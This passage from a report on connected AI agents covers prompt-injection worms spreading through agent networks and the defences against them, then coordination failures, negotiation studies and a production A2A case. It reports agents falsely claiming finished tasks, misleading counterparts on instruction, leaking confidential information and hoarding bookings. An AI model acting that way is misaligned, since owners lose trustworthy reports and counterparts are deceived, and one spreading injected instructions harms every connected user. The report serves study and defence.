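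Newer models do much better on some tests. Microsoft found that in a simulated marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was nearly immune to injections that worked on GPT-4o and two small open models. Near immunity may be enough for an agent with a few contacts and a short memory, but perhaps not for one that serves thousands of customers and stores what they tell it.

An average success rate can also be misleading when agents share a model. Suppose 5% of attempts to compromise an agent with a malicious message succeed. If every message has a 5% chance with each agent, p is 0.05. But if one message in twenty works on every agent, an attacker who finds that message can spread it with p equal to 1. With ten contacts and a 20% chance of recovery, kp/r would then be 50 instead of 2.5. Testers should therefore report the success rate of the best message as well as the average.

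An owner's risk also depends on how well other owners secure their agents. Suppose 90% of agents have careful owners who have cut p to 1%, while the remaining 10% have a p of 50%. The average p is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If agents meet at random, with ten contacts per period and a 20% chance of recovery, kp/r is 2.95 and an outbreak grows. If every owner were careful, kp/r would be 0.5. The careful owners' agents would suffer much less than the others, but they would repeatedly receive malicious messages from agents whose security their owners can't inspect or improve. Securing every agent separately would prevent the outbreak, but no single owner can secure them all.

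The reply also applies only to injected instructions. A false stock figure contains no command that an agent could refuse, and an agent that never believed other agents would be useless. Since p can't be zero for honest mistakes, owners have to rely on checking facts, limiting contact between agents and speeding up recovery.

### The cost of containment

Each of those measures removes a benefit of connecting agents. In a 2025 experiment on this trade-off, researchers tested four defences against malicious instructions spreading through a network of agents. Two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely, and two were general safety instructions. The defences reduced the spread, but the agents also tended to become worse at working together. An agent that has learned to distrust strange requests may also refuse legitimate ones from other agents.

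Checking also adds work. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams needed 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and completed about the same share of tasks overall. The orchestrator did catch errors. Agents left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator and in 24.1% when nobody checked them. Whether that justifies nearly four times as many turns depends on how serious a mistake would be.

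Another defence, *Cowpox*, limits the expected number of infections among agents that process images by raising the rate at which infected agents recover. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) tries to stop infectious images without making all the agents behave alike, since uniform behaviour would remove much of the benefit of having several agents. Its defender needs only the chat histories and image albums of nearby agents, not access to their models or special power over the whole system. But even those records would be hard to get from another company over A2A.

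Microsoft recommends limiting how often agents can send messages and how many times others can forward them, and quarantining suspicious ones. The bicycle maker can easily limit how many new agents its purchasing agent contacts in a day. A limit on forwarding needs wider agreement, because a malicious or careless agent could reset the count, and an honest one could lose track of it by rewriting the message. In one of Microsoft's tests, an agent turned an attacker's short instruction into a friendly questionnaire, and nothing in the new message pointed back to the attacker.

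No simple rule yet predicts which combination of measures will work. *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a report on work in progress, finds that security depends jointly on the model, the structure of the agent team and the setting, and recommends testing whole systems. A company can do this for its own agents, but testing contagion over A2A would require several companies to connect copies of their agents in an isolated network and release a harmless worm.

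### Outbreaks over MCP and A2A

These worm experiments ran in simulations or controlled networks, so none documents an outbreak among companies that connect their agents through MCP or A2A. OpenClaw's agents infected each other through chat channels and an add-on marketplace, and Microsoft's agents did so through the platform's own messages. Anderson describes real incidents, but they involved agents that coordinated or attackers who divided up a task, not a message that copied itself from victim to victim.

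A worm could use either protocol without exploiting a flaw in it. Microsoft's worm needed a directory of agents, a way to message them and access to private data. A2A offers ways to find and message other agents, and MCP can provide access to the data. The main obstacle may be that most agents still have few outside contacts, which will change if the protocols are widely adopted.

An outbreak could also be hard to recognise, because each company would see only one odd request come in and a few go out. Only someone who could compare many companies' records would see that the requests were copies. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that no worm had spread this way.

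## Do connected agents fail to cooperate when nobody attacks?

The security view is little help against failures that involve no attacker, such as the spiral of early orders and rising prices. These failures range from misunderstandings between agents with the same goal to standoffs between agents with different goals.

### Two sets of traffic rules

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination, the failure of agents with the same objective to cooperate, in a simulation where two drivers had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene to both drivers. The drivers trained on conflicting rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

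Each driver follows its own country's rule, so testing either one alone would reveal no mistake. Pulling right blocks the road only if the other car pulls left. Replacing the second driver with a parked car would remove the harm, but the harm would remain if the replacement were a short script that always pulled left. The failure therefore requires a second party with a different convention, but that party doesn't have to be a language model.

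Either owner could solve the problem by adopting the other country's rule. But if both switched without telling each other, the cars would again pull in opposite directions. The owners have to agree on a rule, or someone has to impose one, as governments do for roads.

The researchers created this clash on purpose, with models that are now old, so the 77.5% doesn't show how often conventions clash in practice. Purchasing agents also usually have plenty of time to talk, unlike drivers. If the bicycle maker's agent orders 200 "sets" of brake pads, meaning two pads each, and the wholesaler sells them in sets of four, one question would settle the matter. But Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must first notice the mismatch, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

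### Failures inside a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in the ordinary work of agent teams. Six experts annotated records of seven popular frameworks working on more than 200 tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories. The paper's published dataset now contains more than 1,600 annotated records.

| Category | Typical problem | Share of failures |
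|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its assigned role or doesn't know when to stop | 44.2% |
| Between agents | An agent ignores a colleague's message or fails to ask for a missing detail | 32.3% |
| Checking | The team finishes too early or doesn't test its result properly | 23.5% |

The 32.3% is a share of the failures found, not of the tasks attempted. It is also a poor estimate of how many failures require several agents, because the category includes drifting from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, which a lone agent can also do. All the teams worked for a single principal, whose developers could inspect and change every agent.

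### Would one agent do better?

A more direct test is to give the same work to one agent and to a pair that divides it. If the one agent succeeds and the pair fails, dividing the work caused the failure.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two features to an open-source program. The features are compatible but affect overlapping or related code. In the paired version, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the program, and the agents can exchange messages. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features.

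Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered success from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Being able to send messages didn't significantly improve agents' success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging. It did reduce clashing edits. Agents could agree on who would change which lines, but often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines perfectly but never discussed the values their code should use.

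Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent ignored work that its partner had clearly announced. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The other 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Neither agent could see its partner's copy of the program, a restriction similar to A2A's opaque execution.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates are probably too low. But broken tasks would also hurt lone agents, and ordinary pairs still did worse than single agents when Du and colleagues compared agents running on the same model. On 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using their system, Relic, solved 28.

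Relic lets agents propose rules when they run into trouble, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface. Once the group adopts a rule, software enforces it. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that pairs are better than single agents, but the rise from 13 to 28 shows that the model could work in a team much better. Relic also changes how agents choose their next action, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement.

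Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the rules. New agents took over from an earlier team, and their programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests when they received none of the team's rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules.

Even a strong model can fail to coordinate when it lacks information. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to adapt their code to a change being made elsewhere in the project. Three models, including a frontier one, failed every time without a plan that told them about the change. With the plan, frontier models always adapted and a small model did so 60% of the time. A single agent would have made the change itself and so would have known about it.

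These experiments provide good evidence for the interaction view, since the same models could do the work when one agent had all of it. They also suggest an easy remedy, which is not to divide the work. Other comparisons find that dividing it often brings little benefit anyway:

- Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six systems that design agent teams automatically with one model that answered five times and took the majority answer. The single model usually did better, sometimes at less than a tenth of the cost. A team designed by experts did better than the automatic ones on a task that suited division.
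- *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both sides the same amount of reasoning, measured in tokens. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required linking several facts.
- *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported gains below the level of noise it had measured.

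A company that owns all the agents involved can therefore avoid many of these failures by using fewer agents. The bicycle maker and the wholesaler don't have that option, because a single agent for both would have to represent the buyer and the seller at once, and would know how much each was willing to concede.

Better models may help too. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of agents with physical tasks, found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while a small open model's fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. This fits what Hammond and colleagues expect, which is that miscoordination will decline as models improve. Some will remain, though, if agents lack facts that their partners never share.

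### An A2A system in daily use

Figures can lose their sources when they pass between agents. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how this happened at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's assistant, Buzz, passes questions about a customer's data to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run inside the same program. Three others had to run separately, and Eon connected them through A2A.

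A separate agent might report, for example, that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. Buzz received such a number as text, without the source tables, their age or the definition of "succeeded", and stated it as a fact that readers could not check. A2A also had no place for the asker's identity, which mattered because "active customer" could mean different things to different teams.

A related problem arose when a remote agent failed. Its error often arrived with no text that the model could read, and the framework could drop it. Buzz then received nothing, didn't notice, and answered from whatever information it already had. Eon began turning every error into text, but at first this led Buzz to keep mentioning one old error in later answers.

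Most of these failures are ordinary software problems. A database tool could mislead a lone agent in the same way by returning "41,203" through MCP with no source. A2A makes the mistake easier because it usually carries data that another agent has already interpreted. According to Schifter, an MCP server returns data for the caller to interpret, while a remote agent has already decided what the data mean.

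Eon fixed the missing sources with an A2A extension that sends the original query, the age of the data and any caveats along with the answer. Both agents have to support the extension, which is easy when one company controls both agents, but the bicycle maker couldn't make the wholesaler install it. Schifter would choose A2A again but acknowledges that it added failure modes. The account covers one company's system and gives no failure rates.

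### A game of refundable reservations

Eon's agents all had the same goal, to give the user a correct answer. Clearer messages help much less when agents have different goals. Hammond and colleagues, for example, imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

The same could happen with a courier's delivery slots. Two rival bicycle makers each have a purchasing agent, and cancelling a slot is free. Each agent can hold back and book only the slot it needs, or hoard slots to keep its options open. The table shows each company's gain, with the first company's listed first.

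| | Second agent holds back | Second agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent hoards** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent holds back, the first gains 4 by hoarding and 3 by holding back. If the second hoards, the first gains 1 by hoarding and nothing by holding back. Hoarding is therefore better for the first agent whatever the second does, and the same reasoning applies to the second. So both hoard and gain 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It counts as conflict because both would have done better, gaining 3 each, if both had held back.

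Perfect defences against prompt injection would not change this result, because neither agent has received a malicious instruction. Stricter logins would not change it either, because both agents are who they claim to be. Each agent has permission to book slots because its job requires it. The numbers in the table are already for the case where nobody attacks.

An owner can't solve the problem alone either. If the first bicycle maker orders its agent to hold back while its rival keeps hoarding, the first maker's gain drops from 1 to 0. Testing the agent against a fixed timetable would not reveal the problem, because the test would include no rival that the agent could leave without a slot.

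The courier can change the agents' payoffs by charging for cancellations. If hoarding costs an agent a fee c, it gets 4 − c against a rival that holds back and 1 − c against one that hoards. Holding back is better in both cases if c is greater than 1. A limit on open bookings would also work if the courier can tell when several agents belong to the same company. Such a limit resembles access control, but the courier imposes it, and it works by changing what the agents can gain from each other.

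Repeated dealings can help without any fee. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each agent holds back until its rival hoards, then hoards forever. Two agents that always hold back expect to gain 3/(1 − δ) each. An agent that breaks the pattern gains 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Two companies that expect to meet again at least a third of the time can therefore restrain each other, but only if each can recognise the other and tell when it has hoarded.

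### Evidence from negotiations and markets

Early evidence that language models fail to cooperate over shared resources came from GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. As Hammond and colleagues report, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often took more too.

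Newer models still miss possible gains when they negotiate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had a different principal and its own private documents and instructions. No outsider attacked the agents, but some principals told their agents to mislead the other side.

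In the contract negotiations, agents reached 175 valid agreements. In 73 of them (42%), both sides recorded the same terms but missed value that a different contract would have captured. This counts as conflict even though they reached a deal.

The cause is less clear. Some agents may have bargained badly, and others may have hidden information that would have led to a better deal. People with private information also miss better deals, so a comparison with human negotiators would make the 42% easier to judge.

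The same experiments produced miscoordination among agents with shared goals. An agent could look up which other agents were available, but it contacted them mainly when the task's wording named documents they held. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report. Another agent in its directory had the report, but the first agent had never asked for it.

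Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers recognise that a lone agent may trust its tools just as much. But in a negotiation, the claim may come from a party that benefits if the agent believes it.

Checking only the final result can miss such failures. In one dispute over a service outage, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage during the negotiation. The vendor could find this leak by reading its own agent's messages, without access to the customer's agent. To find the problem before a real negotiation, it would still need to test its agent against a realistic opponent.

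The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, and they say their findings show which failures occur, not how often each model has them. Still, the missed gains show that conflict can occur with current models even without an attacker.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studied a larger group of agents in a simulated market. Some agents acted for customers looking for a restaurant or a building contractor, and others acted for the businesses. The best models came close to the ideal total benefit, but only when the search system showed them suitable businesses. Results became much worse as the market grew.

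All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A tester can find this bias in a single agent by showing it the same offers in a different order. But the bias affects other companies only when agents trade in a market. If many buyers' agents favour the first offer, a wholesaler has more reason to make its sales agent faster than to improve its brake pads.

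Improving the models would not necessarily solve these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, but they don't expect the same of conflict. In the reservation game, for example, a model that calculates its gains more accurately has more reason to hoard. A better model might also propose an agreement, but its rival would still need a reason to keep it.

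### Agents that meet outside simulations

*Agents of Chaos* tested agents in messier conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had their own email accounts and could talk to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Some researchers attacked the agents and others used them normally. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open model.

Some agents got stuck in loops and consumed resources without control. Several agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed otherwise, which is dangerous if another agent relies on the report. The study also recorded agents sharing useful knowledge and coordinating their response to a suspicious request. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is limited evidence about what agents would do on their own.

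Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. This shows how quickly agents can gather in one place, but it doesn't measure how well they cooperate.

Personal assistants have begun to contact one another too. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, quotes a person who asked an AI assistant to get a Netflix code from their sister's assistant. Hylak argues that ordinary permissions don't fit such exchanges. A roommate's agent might reasonably ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap, but not what Hylak's most embarrassing purchase was, even though both questions require access to the same list of orders. The post is an opinion supported by anecdotes, but it identifies a real difficulty, because whether an agent should answer depends on a social convention the two agents may not share.

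Very little of the evidence on cooperation comes from agents doing real work over MCP or A2A:

| Evidence | Setting | Connection between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, including GovSim | Simulations | Neither protocol |
| Cemri and colleagues | Test runs of team frameworks | Neither protocol |
| Khatua and colleagues; Du and colleagues | Programming tests | Neither protocol |
| Bansal and colleagues | Simulated market | A protocol built for the experiment |
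| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Laboratory runs with invented tasks | MCP tools, with A2A in some runs |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Live agents in a laboratory | Discord and email |
| Schifter | A commercial product | A2A |

Only Schifter's account describes A2A in regular use, and it concerns lost information rather than clashing interests. The best evidence of conflict between agents with different principals comes from laboratory experiments. Real companies have money and reputations at stake, which could make their agents more careful or more aggressive than those in the experiments.

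### What the protocols leave to others

Neither protocol's way of carrying messages seems to cause these failures. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A connections with a simple relay, the results didn't change systematically. Cemri and colleagues note that MCP and A2A standardise messages but don't fix the failures they found in agent teams.

The protocols mainly affect how often strangers' agents interact. At Eon, a customer can add an outside agent to Buzz by entering a web address and login details, and the next question can go to that agent. The bicycle maker's agent could deal with a new supplier every week. This creates more chances to trade, but also means more partners with unfamiliar conventions and fewer who would lose future business by behaving badly.

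Agents have to get shared meanings from somewhere else. A2A lets an agent announce an extension, such as Eon's record of sources, but Schifter reports that an agent that doesn't recognize an extension has no registry in which to look up its meaning.

A2A also doesn't make agents keep their commitments. If the sales agent promises to hold a price of €4 until Friday, a signature could prove that it sent the promise, but the protocol attaches no penalty to breaking it. Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a complement to A2A, uses signed mandates that can show a buyer authorised an agent's payment. These mandates don't make the seller keep a slot free or stop a buyer from reserving ten slots that it plans to cancel.

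A2A also doesn't decide who is right when agents disagree. The wholesaler's agent can mark a task as completed even if the bicycle maker receives the wrong pads. In one experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent holding a buyer's money in escrow noticed that two tracking numbers conflicted and kept the money indefinitely instead of refunding it. In another, a security agent told the other agents to block a malicious software package, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway because the message wasn't binding.

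Companies can still use contracts and courts, although Hammond and colleagues describe the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped. A marketplace operator can settle many problems sooner by requiring deposits, limiting reservations or appointing an arbitrator. In auctions run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a rule that awarded the sale to the highest authorised sealed bid defeated deceptive bidders, although it did not make them honest. But two agents that find each other through an Agent Card on the open internet may have no operator to set such a rule.
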